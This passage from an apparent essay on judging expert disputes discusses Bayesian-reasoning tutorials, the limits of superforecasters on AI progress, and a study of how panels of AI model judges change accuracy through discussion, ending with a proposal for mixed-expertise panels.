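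Training can have a larger effect on problems that supply all the numbers. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared two computer tutorials in *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001). One taught people to put probabilities into Bayes' rule, and the other to turn the probabilities into counts of cases. People who took the second tutorial learned more and remembered what they learned for longer. A judge with this training could combine Alice's figures correctly, but would still need to know whether to believe them.

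Superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which suggests that forecasting skill can't replace subject knowledge. A panel of judges could combine different skills. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58% to 64%, while panels of seven copies of one model got slightly worse. In three-member panels of copies, outvoted judges switched to the majority's answer 26% of the time when they were right, but only 18% of the time when they were wrong.

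The members of the mixed panels differed in their models and in the personal backgrounds described in their prompts, but not in expertise. For the drug dispute, a panel might include a pharmacologist to judge the figures, a trained forecaster to combine them, and someone to trace which studies share patients or methods. Training for that last job has received much less attention than training in probability.
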